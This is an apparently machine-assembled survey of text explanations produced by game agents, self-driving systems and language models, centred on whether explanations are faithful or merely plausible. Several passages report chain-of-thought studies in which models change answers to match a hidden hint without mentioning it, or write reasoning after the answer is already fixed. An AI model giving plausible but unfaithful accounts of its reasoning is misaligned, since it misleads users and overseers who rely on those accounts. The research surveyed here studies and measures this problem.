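# Natural language explanations in reinforcement learning, self-driving cars and mathematical problem solving

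## Text explanations and the three kinds of machine that give them

A text explanation is a sentence or short passage that an AI system produces to give the reason for an action or an answer. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) mentions earlier systems from the mid-2000s that turned simulation logs and the output of planning programs into English. Later systems use neural networks, which learn from examples and whose internal calculations are large arrays of numbers that nobody can read directly. People want text explanations mainly because they can't read these calculations, but for the same reason it is hard to tell whether an explanation is true of the system.

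Game-playing agents, self-driving cars and programs that solve mathematics problems have all produced text explanations. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that comments on the moves of a program playing Frogger, an arcade game in which the player steers a frog across a road full of cars and then over a river on floating logs. For one move, the system produced the sentence "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) pairs a description of what a car does with a reason. For example, the vehicle slows down "because it is approaching an intersection and the light is red."

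In mathematics the explanation is the written solution. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 algebra word problems with their solutions. In one of them, two trains running in opposite directions pass a man on a platform in 27 and 17 seconds and pass each other in 23 seconds, and the question asks for the ratio of their speeds. The solution calls the speeds x and y, which makes the trains 27x and 17y metres long, and continues:

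(27x + 17y) / (x + y) = 23

27x + 17y = 23x + 23y

4x = 6y

x / y = 3/2

A person wrote these lines, and the researchers trained a model to produce lines like them.

### How each machine reaches its decision

The Frogger program is an agent that learned by reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard description of this method. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. It then enters a new state and receives a numerical reward. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

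Q-learning is one way to learn a policy. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. After each move it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for hopping left is 2, the hop earns no reward, and the best estimate in the new state is 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the estimate for hopping left rises to 2 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2) = 5.5. After many games, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

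The sentence about the log comes from a separate network, an encoder-decoder, a design researchers first used mainly for machine translation and dialogue. The encoder compresses a sequence of symbols into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns that list into a sentence, word by word. An attention mechanism lets the decoder give more weight to some parts of the input as it picks each word. Ehsan and colleagues trained their network on the remarks of people who explained their moves aloud while playing. Its input consists of the game board, the frog's position, the latest action and the number of lives left, but not the Q-values that decided the move.

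A driving model also has a policy, though Kim and colleagues' controller learned from recordings of human drivers, not from reward. It takes the four latest frames of dashboard video and sensor readings such as the car's speed, and outputs commands for acceleration and change of course. A network divides the image into regions, and an attention mechanism gives each region a weight, with the weights adding up to one. A region whose weight is close to zero contributes almost nothing to the commands. Other driving models output a trajectory, which is the car's planned path over the next few seconds, given as a series of points. A model that takes camera images and outputs both text and a trajectory is a vision-language-action model, or driving VLA.

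Most systems that solve written mathematics problems are now language models. A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next word, or fragment of a word, given the text so far. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. In a language model, attention runs over text, so the model can use all the earlier words, including the question, as it produces each new one. Text that a model writes before its answer or action is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

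### Text before and after the decision

The Frogger comment is generated after the move, and the text generator in the 2018 driving system takes the predicted acceleration and change of course as inputs. In both systems, the text cannot have influenced the decision it describes. It may still be accurate, but that depends on how the builders connected the text generator to the controller.

Text that comes before the answer could have influenced it. Ling and colleagues' model writes the solution before it picks an option, and for that reason they call the solution "a more faithful representation of the steps". With a language model, this order is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the question is still available to the model when it produces the answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) explain that information can pass from the prompt P through the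 chain of thought C to the answer A, or directly from P to A. In their example, someone adds a misleading hint to the prompt. The model changes its answer to match the hint, but its written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

Jia and colleagues set three conditions for the written reasoning to count as the real route:

- It is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer. In the notation of information theory, H(A | C) is low.
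- It is complete if the prompt has almost nothing to add about the answer once the reasoning is known, so that I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- It is necessary if altering the reasoning alters the answer.

A trace can be sufficient but not necessary, meaning that its reasoning points clearly to the answer but the model would have given the same answer without it. Even a careful reading of the transcript cannot rule this out.

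Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found signs of this in five small language models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on questions with two possible answers. They recorded each model's internal activity just before the reasoning began and used a simple linear formula to predict the final answer from it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored above 0.98 for questions about anachronisms and about acceptable social behaviour. Scores were lower, from 0.69 to 0.88, for logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots in correctly answered cases, the answer changed at most a fifth of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task.

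These models are small and many of the questions are easy to answer immediately, so the figures are weak evidence about long mathematical solutions. They do show that writing reasoning before an answer doesn't prove that a model used it. But when Cox and colleagues inserted mistaken reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions, even though it could do that task without any reasoning text.

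Replacing the reasoning is an intervention, a test that changes one thing, such as the text or an object in the image, and records what else changes. The thing to change depends on the machine. Editing the sentence in the 2018 driving system would reveal nothing about the braking, because the system produces the command first. A tester would have to alter the image, for instance by turning the red light green, and observe both the command and the sentence. If the sentence changes with the light, it is grounded, meaning that it depends on what is in the input. This would still not show what the controller responded to, because the car might have braked for the vehicle ahead even though the sentence, generated from the same image, mentioned the light.

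### Faithful, plausible and correct

The usual terms for this problem come from work on language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have one property without the other. In Frogger, "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log" is plausible, but it comes from a network that never received the Q-values. The 2017 paper by Ehsan and colleagues gives a literal alternative, "the action had the highest Q value given this state." This is faithful for a Q-learning agent but tells an ordinary player almost nothing.

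Jacovi and Goldberg think confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has good reason to rely on it.

Correctness is separate from both plausibility and faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct without being faithful, if the model reached the same conclusion by another line of reasoning. The algebra about the two trains is valid whoever writes it, but a model might have picked 3/2 because it had seen a near copy of the problem in training, and then produced the same four equations. A student could still learn the method from them, but they would mislead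 someone who wants to know whether the model can handle a new problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with explanations does not settle it either. They describe a made-up system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although the highlights do not reflect how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be faithful in every case, since explanations simplify, and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and inputs.

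There is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) criticises this lack and argues that the way language models are trained favours plausible text over faithful text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the decision process being impossible to observe directly, so researchers have to use proxies that rest on different assumptions. These proxies can conflict. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. The first model acknowledged the hint in 89.4 per cent of cases and the second in 54.3 per cent. The first model scored higher than the second on a measure of necessity that tracks how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the reasoning, but lower on another that blocks the answer's access to the reasoning altogether.

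### Lipton's account

Some of these worries predate reasoning traces. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two ways of making a model understandable. Transparency concerns how the model works, while post-hoc interpretability concerns the question "what else can the model tell me?" Text explanations are post-hoc, as are visualizations and comparisons to similar cases. Lipton notes that people are interpretable only in this second sense, since the process by which someone decides may differ from the process by which they explain the decision. Post-hoc explanations are attractive in practice because a builder can add them to an opaque model without making it worse at its task.

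Lipton's example is a reinforcement learner that chooses actions to maximize its return, and a second model that turns the learner's state into a verbal account of its strategy. The second model learns to reproduce human players' explanations. Lipton writes that its output "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they appear." He credits the design to Krening and colleagues, but in the paper he cites, *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), people explain the game Mario Bros. to the agent instead, and software sorts their sentences into advice and warnings that guide its early choices. The system Lipton describes is much closer to the Frogger commentator, which a team including two of the same researchers presented a year after his essay.

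Lipton warns that if builders optimize explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands, they may end up, deliberately or not, with an algorithm that produces "misleading but plausible explanations." He compares this to officials attributing admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality," which often disguises racial or gender discrimination. He does not dismiss post-hoc explanations, but he asks anyone who offers one to set a clear objective for it and show evidence that it meets that objective.

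### Four views of what the text is for

Researchers have set quite different objectives for text explanations. Ehsan and colleagues want the text to satisfy a listener, so it should resemble what a person would say in the agent's place. They call this rationalization, and accept that it need not reflect how the agent decided. Kim and colleagues want the text to report the controller's own state, and call the result an introspective explanation. In mathematics, Ling and colleagues treat the text as part of the computation, because the system reaches the answer through the written steps. Sceptics hold that the text does not show how the system decided, whatever its builders intended. They base this partly on Lipton's warning and the experiments of Cox and colleagues.

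Experiments can settle much of this disagreement. If the system does its computation in the text, changing the steps of a solution should change the answer, and changing a driving model's stated reason should change what the car does. If the text reports the controller's state, people who read it should get better at predicting the system's behaviour. Listeners' ratings test only whether the text satisfies them. In mathematics, the text may not need to be faithful at all, because a reader can check a solution line by line without knowing how the machine found it. Where the text does not reflect the decision, it is uncertain whether training can correct the mismatch or only makes the text more convincing.

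## Game agents that explain themselves as a human player would

The case for rationalization starts from how people explain themselves. Ehsan and colleagues observe in their 2017 paper, as Lipton does, that people's explanations may not reveal how they decided. When pressed, people who lack full access to their own reasons are likely to make up a plausible explanation on the spot. Listeners still accept these explanations as "providing some lay insight into the mind of the other." If such explanations work between people, they might also work when a machine gives them.

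Someone working with a robot on a search and rescue mission may want to know immediately why it did something unexpected, and may know nothing about machine learning. Q-values would mean little to this person, but they could easily follow a sentence that sounds like a teammate's, which a translation network can produce in real time. Ehsan and colleagues accept that this sacrifices some accuracy, and think people who need a deeper explanation may have to get it another way. They also expect people to feel more rapport with a machine that talks like a person, and to be more willing to use it.

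People have broadly similar minds, so a reason that sounds right to the listener has a fair chance of being close to the speaker's real one. We have much less reason to assume this about a Q-learning program, which weakens the analogy. Ehsan and colleagues themselves note that reinforcement learning agents do not learn to play Frogger as people do.

### The 2017 system

Twelve people on three continents recorded themselves playing Frogger while thinking aloud. They transcribed the recordings with an online service and matched their remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs of an action and a reason. The researchers used these pairs to build a grammar, a set of rules that generates sentences resembling the players' remarks. The grammar generates each sentence based on a triple (s₁, a, s₂), where s₁ is the state before the move, a is the action and s₂ is the state after it. Each state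 consists of the frog's coordinates and the layout of the board.

The researchers used the grammar to generate a sentence for every possible triple. They set aside 20 per cent of the examples under each rule for testing and copied the rest until each rule had 1,000 training examples. They also blanked out a random 30 per cent of the map's rows in these examples to stop the network from fitting them too closely. The network then learned to translate a triple into a sentence.

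The same reason can be worded in many ways, so Ehsan and colleagues checked whether the network's sentences matched the right grammar rule, not the exact wording. For each sentence from the network, they found the most similar sentence in the grammar, using a standard measure of word overlap from machine translation. They counted the output as accurate if the rule behind that sentence had also produced the test sentence. The network scored 0.777 on a map with 25 per cent obstacles, 0.687 at 50 per cent and 0.80 at 75 per cent. Always choosing the most common rule scored between 0.168 and 0.204, and choosing sentences at random scored zero.

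"Accuracy" here means agreement with the grammar, which is the researchers' generalization of what twelve people said. The calculation does not involve the agent. The triples include moves that a trained agent would never make, and two agents with different policies would get the same sentence for the same move. Rationalization requires only that the network learn which remarks suit which situations, and the scores show that it did.

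To find out whether people liked the network's rationalizations, the researchers asked 53 adults to imagine being confined to a protective dome and relying on robots to fetch their food. The outside world was Frogger with new graphics. Three robots made identical moves, and participants watched them both succeed and fail. The first robot gave the rationalizations, the second only announced its action ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numerical utility values. Participants then ranked the robots by how satisfying they found each one's output.

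The rationalizing robot received the most first places, the announcing robot the most second places and the numerical robot the most third places. All three differences were statistically significant (p = 0.0059 for the rationalizing robot over the announcing robot, and p < 0.001 for the other two). One participant wrote that the rationalizing robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot", though another complained that it "talks too much".

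Neither of the other robots gave a reason in words, so the study shows that people prefer a plausible reason to none, but it did not test whether they would prefer a rationalization to a true explanation in equally plain language. Even the advantage over bare announcements may be narrow. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022), two simulated robots played a competitive board game, one explaining its moves and the other only announcing them. People found the explaining robot more lively and human-like, but they did not rate it as more competent, intelligent, likeable or safe.

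### A wider view than the agent's

For the 2019 system, Ehsan and colleagues dropped the grammar and trained the network directly on players' words. They built a version of Frogger that pauses for ten seconds after each move and switches on the player's microphone. Software transcribes the player's explanation, and the player can correct the transcript immediately or in a review after the game. Sixty people explained more than 2,000 moves this way. The researchers also renamed the method "rationale generation", partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses.

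They trained two generators. The focused-view generator receives only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, while the complete-view generator receives the whole board, with about a fifth of the squares blanked out at random to keep it from learning accidental patterns. For a hop to the right, the focused-view generator wrote that there were cars to the left and in front. The complete-view generator wrote that the move was "to be more centered" and left more time to react to a car from either side. For the leftward hop that produced the remark about jumping onto the next log, the complete-view generator wrote a much longer sentence about logs that would not arrive in time and what to do if "the law" went to the right of the screen. "Law" is presumably a transcription error for "log" that the network learned from its training data.

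The researchers gave the focused-view generator a small window because a Q-learning agent had learned to play well with only that much in view. The complete-view generator has information that such an agent lacks, so it can justify a hop by mentioning a truck or a log outside the agent's window, which cannot have been the agent's reason.

In the first user study, 128 people in two equal groups watched five videos, each showing one move with three sentences beside it. One sentence came from a generator (focused-view for one group, complete-view for the other). Another was a player's remark that three researchers had agreed was the best for that move, and the third was a remark picked at random from the players' data. Participants used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed with four statements about each sentence:

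- It made them confident in the character's ability to do its task.
- It looked as if a human had made it.
- It adequately justified the action.
- It helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Both generators did significantly better than the random remarks on all four statements, and significantly worse than the hand-picked human ones. The researchers acknowledge that random remarks are a weak baseline. The complete-view sentences came closer to the human remarks than the focused-view sentences did, but this was because participants rated the human remarks lower when they appeared beside complete-view sentences. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues caution in a workshop version of the work, *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, that this design cannot prove any claim comparing the two generators.

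The second study compared the two directly, with 65 new participants. The complete-view text, which can include things the agent never saw, gave more people confidence in the agent (48 to 15). Participants also preferred it for a companion robot that had just made a mistake (46 to 17) and for one that had done something unexpected but not wrong (45 to 18). They liked its detail and the appearance of long-term planning.

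Ehsan and colleagues took the moves in the videos from human players, not from the agent, and fed them to the generators. Participants could judge how well a sentence suited a move, but not whether it matched a machine's decision, because no machine had chosen the move. Some judged how understandable a sentence was by how closely it resembled their own thinking, and one of them asked whether these were "the same reasons I would" give.

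Yet participants took the text as evidence about the machine. One wanted the detailed version to see how a robot's "mind might be working". Another expected to learn which steps had led to a mistake and then "fix a problem within that reasoning". If the robot had only the small window, this participant might try to fix reasoning that the robot never did.

Ehsan and colleagues can reply that they define rationales as explanations that "don't literally expose the inner workings of an intelligent system". In the workshop version, they describe their system as unpacking the thoughts of a human player, "if they were to play the game". Joyce Chai, a computer scientist at Michigan State University who was not involved in the work, described the rationales in the same way to Communications of the ACM.

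This disclaimer is a fair answer to anyone who accuses the researchers of misdescribing their method. But they also write that rationales "still provide insights about why an agent made a decision", a claim about the agent that neither user study tests. And a person using the robot would see only the rationale, not the disclaimer in the papers.

In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021), two members of the team, discuss a further study with the same three kinds of robot, in which some participants had a background in AI and others did not. The numerical robot displayed its Q-values with no indication of what they were or which action each belonged to. Both groups had unwarranted faith in it, which the researchers had neither intended nor expected. People with an AI background associated the numbers with logical thinking and expected to be able to act on them later, while some of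 the others took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them. Since the Q-values were the real basis of the robot's choices, the result also shows that faithful output can mislead people about a machine's abilities. Ehsan and Riedl recommend explanations that make people stop and reflect, for example by asking what the robot would do if the situation were different.

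### Language models as narrators

Large language models have made such systems much easier to build. A language model can write a fluent reason for a move from a description of what the agent saw and did, so developers don't have to collect players' remarks. The risk is that the reason reflects the language model's assumptions about the agent's goals.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated search and rescue task, where a medic heals victims and an engineer clears rubble. Some agents cleared rubble and rescued victims as soon as they could, while others explored every room first. The researchers had written the agents' rules by hand, so they knew the intention behind each move. An explanation therefore counted as accurate if it matched the agent's intention, unlike in the 2017 Frogger experiment.

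The hardest cases were moves that an agent might make whether it put rescue or exploration first, such as an engineer heading east towards both rubble and an unexplored room. Given samples of the agent's states and actions, GPT-4 named the right strategy in 60 per cent of these cases when the agent put rescue first. When the agent put exploration first, GPT-4 was never right in 20 attempts, because it assumed that the agent was trying to rescue people.

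To correct this, Zhang and colleagues trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the agent. For each move, they gave GPT-4 the tests that led the tree to the agent's action. If the tests covered only unexplored rooms and not visible rubble, the agent was probably exploring. GPT-4 named the right strategy in 90 per cent of the ambiguous cases for both kinds of agent, but identified the exploring agent's immediate goal in only 35 per cent. The tree only imitates the agent, and could arrive at the same action through a different process.

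The 29 people in their user study showed no significant preference for the tree-based explanations over those from raw observations, even though the tree-based ones helped them predict the agent's next move better. They also could not reliably spot false statements. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it at least as much, because it could have been true of some other agent. Zhang and colleagues concede that the explanations are not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process, but argue that an explanation need only be faithful enough to be useful. For example, people explain their pets' behaviour with rough mental models and find these useful for planning their own actions.

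A narrator can also describe a whole policy. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses software to turn an agent's observations and actions over 50 games into plain sentences, and GPT-4-turbo to summarize the patterns. One agent had to find a key and unlock a door while seeing only a 3 × 3 area. The summary described it as reacting only to nearby objects and following the right-hand wall. The narrator received the agent's own limited observations, and the summary reflected that limitation.

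Six graduate students who trained such agents watched videos and wrote their own summaries. On average, GPT-4-turbo's summaries covered 81 per cent of the students' points, and the students accepted 82 per cent of the points in its summaries. The students had seen only the agents' behaviour, so they could not confirm anything about the calculations that produced it. In a separate study of 192 people, 75.5 per cent preferred the text to a video of selected moments, although it made them no better at identifying the agent it described. One participant said the text had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall, but the agent was a trained neural network and nobody had written such a rule into it.

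In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a language model by rewarding it for explanations that get high scores from a second model, which imitates the variety of human listeners' judgements.

Chess offers a stricter test, because software can check many of the statements in an explanation against the board. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, gave six language models a position and a move and asked them to explain the move to a club player. When the models had no chess software to consult, between 10.0 and 55.5 per cent of their checkable statements were false, depending on the model. They also mostly justified whatever move they were given, even when it was a mistake. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines how many bad moves a model catches with how often its criticism is right, they scored between 12.5 and 40.9. With a chess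 engine to consult, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12.5 to 97.6, mainly because it could repeat the engine's verdict.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) looked for reasons that hold beyond a single position. They asked newer language models why a chess engine prefers one move to another, and required each reason to be a feature that a short program can check. A good reason should be true of positions that follow from the better move and false of those that follow from the worse one. It should also be false when a player makes the better move but then loses the advantage. When asked directly, the models often gave details such as the squares the two queens stood on. The reasons from Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1 per cent on new positions.

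The researchers then had each model propose features over 100 rounds, and kept those that were more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. When they drew the explanations from these features, Fable 5's score rose to 29.6 per cent. Their test measures whether a reason is true of chess, a more demanding standard than sounding like a player. Press and Golubev state that they are not measuring whether the explanations reproduce the engine's internal reasoning. Fifteen titled players chose the new explanations over the direct ones in 59.9 per cent of 232 comparisons, but the confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, so the result is compatible with no preference.

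## Explanations tied to the controller's own state

A passenger who reads that the car slowed down "because the light is red" will expect it to slow down at the next red light too, even on an empty road. This expectation is sound only if the light affected the braking. If the controller was reacting to the car ahead, and a separate network picked the light as the most likely reason, the passenger will accept the explanation and later be surprised when the car doesn't slow down for a red light on an empty road.

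Kim and colleagues base their case for introspective explanations on this difference. They want people to accept self-driving cars, anticipate what the cars will do in most situations, and communicate with the cars, for example about preferences. A rationalization can help with acceptance, as the Frogger studies suggest, because it only has to satisfy the listener. Kim and colleagues consider it less helpful for anticipation and communication, which depend on what actually causes the car's behaviour.

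People need an explanation most when the controller reacts to something a person would ignore, or ignores something a person would react to. A text generator that has only learned what people say will hide these cases, while text drawn from the controller's internal state could reveal them. If, as a defender of rationalization could argue, a controller trained on human driving usually reacts to the same things as a human driver, then a humanlike reason will usually be right, but it will only tell passengers what they would have assumed anyway.

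### How the driving system links text to controller

The controller in the 2018 system divides each image into a grid of 12 × 20 regions and represents each region by 64 numbers. It multiplies these numbers by the region's attention weight and adds up the results:

y(t) = Σᵢ αᶜ(t, i) x(t, i)

Here x(t, i) stands for the numbers for region i at time t, and αᶜ(t, i) is the weight the controller gives that region. The controller calculates the acceleration and change of course from this sum and a memory of earlier moments. The weights therefore map the parts of the image that could have influenced the command, and Kim and colleagues use this map to connect the text to the controller.

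The controller is trained first and then frozen. A second network, the text generator, writes a description of the action and a "because" clause as one sequence with a separator between them. It has its own weights for how much each moment of the video counts towards each word.

Kim and colleagues tried two ways of linking the generator to the controller's map. In strong alignment, the generator works directly from the controller's weighted sums, so it gets almost no information about regions that the controller ignored. In weak alignment, the generator has an attention map of its own, and training penalizes it for departing from the controller's map:

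L = λ Σₜ Σᵢ αᶜ(t, i) [ log αᶜ(t, i) − log αʲ(t, i) ]

L is the penalty, and αʲ(t, i) is the weight the generator gives region i at time t. The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another. The outer sum adds these divergences over time, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the other training objectives.

In an image with only two regions, the controller might give a weight of 0.8 to the car ahead and 0.2 to the traffic light. If the generator's weights were 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence would be 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If they were 0.2 and 0.8, it would be about 0.83. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of weights match, and it grows fastest when the generator gives little weight to a region that the controller weights heavily.

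An attention map that spreads its weight evenly over the image gives the explanation generator little guidance, so Kim and colleagues also penalized the controller for spreading its attention widely. The penalty made the maps more selective but the driving slightly worse. At the setting that later produced the best explanations, the average error in acceleration was 2.68 m/s², compared with 2.29 without the penalty.

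Even with perfect alignment, the text could fail to reflect the decision for two reasons. First, a region with a high attention weight does not necessarily influence the command. Earlier work by two members of the team removed regions that had no causal effect, which eliminated about 60 per cent of the area with high attention. Kim and colleagues did not apply this filter in the 2018 system and left it for future research. Second, the map shows where the relevant information was but does not identify it. If a traffic light and a pedestrian fall in the same region, the generator has to choose which to mention, and it learned to make that choice by training on sentences that people wrote.

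### Observers' reasons as a standard

These sentences come from Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X), a dataset that Kim and colleagues built for the purpose. It contains 26,228 annotations of 6,984 dashcam videos, which total about 77 hours of driving. The researchers hired online workers who knew the US rules of the road and asked them to imagine being driving instructors. The workers marked when each action began and ended, described it, and gave the reason in a separate box. One annotation describes a car moving into the left lane "because the school bus in front of it is stopping."

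The workers had not driven the cars, so their annotations are rationalizations too, as the researchers acknowledge. The drivers in the videos were people, not the neural controller, so each annotation in BDD-X is an observer's guess about why a person did something. The researchers use these guesses to score sentences about a network. They would have preferred a record of the controller's own reasons, but they write that it is "currently impossible" to obtain one from people.

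Observers also agree less about why a driver acted than about what the driver did. Two workers independently annotated each of 998 videos, and the researchers compared their wording using CIDEr, which measures phrase overlap and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. Where the two workers marked roughly the same stretch of video, their descriptions scored 142.60 and their reasons 97.49. Randomly matched annotations scored 39.40 for descriptions and 28.39 for reasons.

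Kim and colleagues evaluated the generators by comparing the generated reasons with the annotations using CIDEr-D, a variant of the CIDEr metric. They also had three judges rate each reason on a four-point scale for 250 randomly chosen stretches of video. A reason counted as correct if at least two of its judges gave it one of the top two ratings.

| Text generator | CIDEr-D for reasons | Rated correct, out of 250 |
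|---|---|---|
| No alignment (rationalization) | 61.99 | 160 (64.0%) |
| Strong alignment | 66.09 | 156 (62.4%) |
| Weak alignment | 69.52 | 165 (66.0%) |

The differences in the human ratings are too small to show which method is best. With 250 clips, the standard error of each percentage is about 3 points (√(0.64 × 0.36 / 250) ≈ 0.03), and weak alignment beat rationalization by five clips, or 2 points. The judges rated the same clips for all three methods, so a clip-by-clip comparison might detect a smaller difference, but the paper gives only the totals.

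Alignment shows a clearer benefit in the automatic scores, though the table probably overstates it. The table's aligned generators used a controller with more selective attention, and the paper reports no results for an unaligned generator with that controller. When every controller's attention was unrestricted, weak alignment raised the score only from 61.99 to 64.19, and strong alignment to 62.24.

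A higher CIDEr-D score also means only that a reason is closer to what an observer would say. Kim and colleagues describe the gain as improved plausibility. The controller learned from human drivers, so its attention map probably highlights many of the things an observer would mention. In one clip, the controller gave weight to the vehicle ahead, and the aligned generators wrote that the car in front was moving slowly. The unaligned generator, whose map missed that vehicle, wrote "because it's turning to the right."

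The low human rating for strong alignment may come from a conflict between faithful and plausible text. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may give weight to places where a stop sign could have been, and that this may confuse the generator. Checking an empty corner for a sign can be part of a driving decision, but observers rarely mention signs that aren't there, so a generator trained on their sentences has no good way to describe this part of the decision.

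None of these tests asked people to predict what the car would do next, although helping people anticipate the car's behaviour was a main argument for introspective explanations. BDD-X has nevertheless become a standard benchmark. Many studies of driving models that combine vision and language have used it, according to *X-Blocks* (2026), which analyses the wording of 16,392 BDD-X explanations. Studies that score a model's text against BDD-X measure how well it agrees with observers' explanations.

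### Scoring text against the driving model

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hint-AD*, found a way to score some text against the driving model itself. They credit Kim and colleagues with the first system of this kind. That 2018 system shares only an attention map, while theirs passes on the results of each stage of the driving model's calculation. They used two existing driving models that detect and track the objects around the car, predict how these will move, and plan the car's trajectory. An adapter converts the results into input for the language model LLaMA-2-7B.

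During training, the researchers also asked the language model how many objects of each type the driving model had detected, where a particular object was, how fast it was moving, and which points the planned trajectory would pass through. Software took the correct answers from the driving model's results, not from people or the real scene, so if the driving model had missed a pedestrian, the correct count left that pedestrian out.

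On new scenes, Ding and colleagues measured the distance between the position stated in the text and the planned position two seconds ahead. The average was 2.98, presumably in metres, against 10.12 for a version without access to the intermediate results. With access, the error in counting objects fell from 5.82 to 2.36, and the error in locating them from 10.01 to 1.22. These figures directly measure how well text reports a driving model's internal results, a measurement BDD-X cannot provide.

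They cover the "what" much better than the "why". A language model can report the planned trajectory accurately and still give the wrong reason for it. Ding and colleagues had to use human annotations again for the reasons, in a new dataset covering 34,000 moments of driving. The system scored 21.7 on CIDEr with all the intermediate results, 18.6 with none, and 22.3 when the researchers withheld only the predicted movements of other road users. These movements often matter to a driving decision, so the slightly higher score without them suggests that CIDEr is a poor guide to whether the text draws on the right information.

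The approach also requires a driving model with separate stages whose results have a known meaning. Ding and colleagues note that a model without such stages would need a different adapter.

### Reasons calculated from a policy

In reinforcement learning, a program can sometimes calculate the reason for an action first and then put it into words. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) is an early example. A Markov decision process formally describes a task by listing the possible states and actions, the reward for each, and the probability that an action will lead from one state to another. A program can use this description to calculate the best action in every state.

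To explain why an action is best, Khan and colleagues split its value into parts. They write the value of a policy π from a starting state s₀ as

V(s₀) = Σ f(s) r(s)

where r(s) is the reward the policy earns in state s, and f(s) is the number of times it can expect to reach that state, with later visits counting for less if the task discounts the future. Each product f(s) r(s) is a possible reason for the action: it leads to this state so often, and the state is worth so much.

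A full list of these products would be far too long to read. Khan and colleagues therefore look for a minimal sufficient explanation, the shortest selection that still proves the action is best. They keep the selected terms at their true values and assume the lowest possible reward for everything left out. This gives a total V(MSE), and the selection is sufficient if

V(s₀) ≥ V(MSE) > Q(s₀, a) for every other action a.

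Here Q(s₀, a) is the value of action a, as in Q-learning. Suppose the best action is worth 10, made up of terms worth 6, 3 and 1, and the lowest possible reward is zero. If the next-best action is worth 8, the largest term is not enough to show that the best action is better, but the largest two are, because they add up to 9. If the next-best action is worth 5, the largest term is enough.

A program then inserts the selected terms into fixed sentences. One of the two test systems prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands, and its explanations are for caregivers. In one situation it recommended giving no prompt. According to the explanation, this would lead to clean, dry hands "about 0.71 times", more than any other action would, and earn the no-prompt reward about 12.71 times. The second figure is above one because the system can earn that reward at every step.

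In 382 randomly generated situations, explanations for the handwashing system never needed more than 6 of the 19 available terms. The other test system recommended university courses, based on records of 14,000 students. Its explanations needed one term in 134 cases and two in the remaining 48. Explanations were longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

Khan and colleagues showed the course explanations to 37 computer science students, who gave 111 ratings. In 59 per cent of cases the students understood the explanation without further information, and in 71 per cent they found it helped them decide. The explanation changed their minds in nine of the 26 cases where they had disagreed with the recommendation. But 65 per cent found explanations written by human advisors easier to understand.

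This method can't produce an explanation that supports the wrong action, because no selection of terms could prove that a worse action is best. But the proof depends on the designers' description of the task. Students who still disagreed with a recommendation did so mostly because the description left out something they cared about, such as their interests or career plans. When a neural network controls the agent, the estimates of value themselves may be wrong, and there may be no exact description of the task to check them against.

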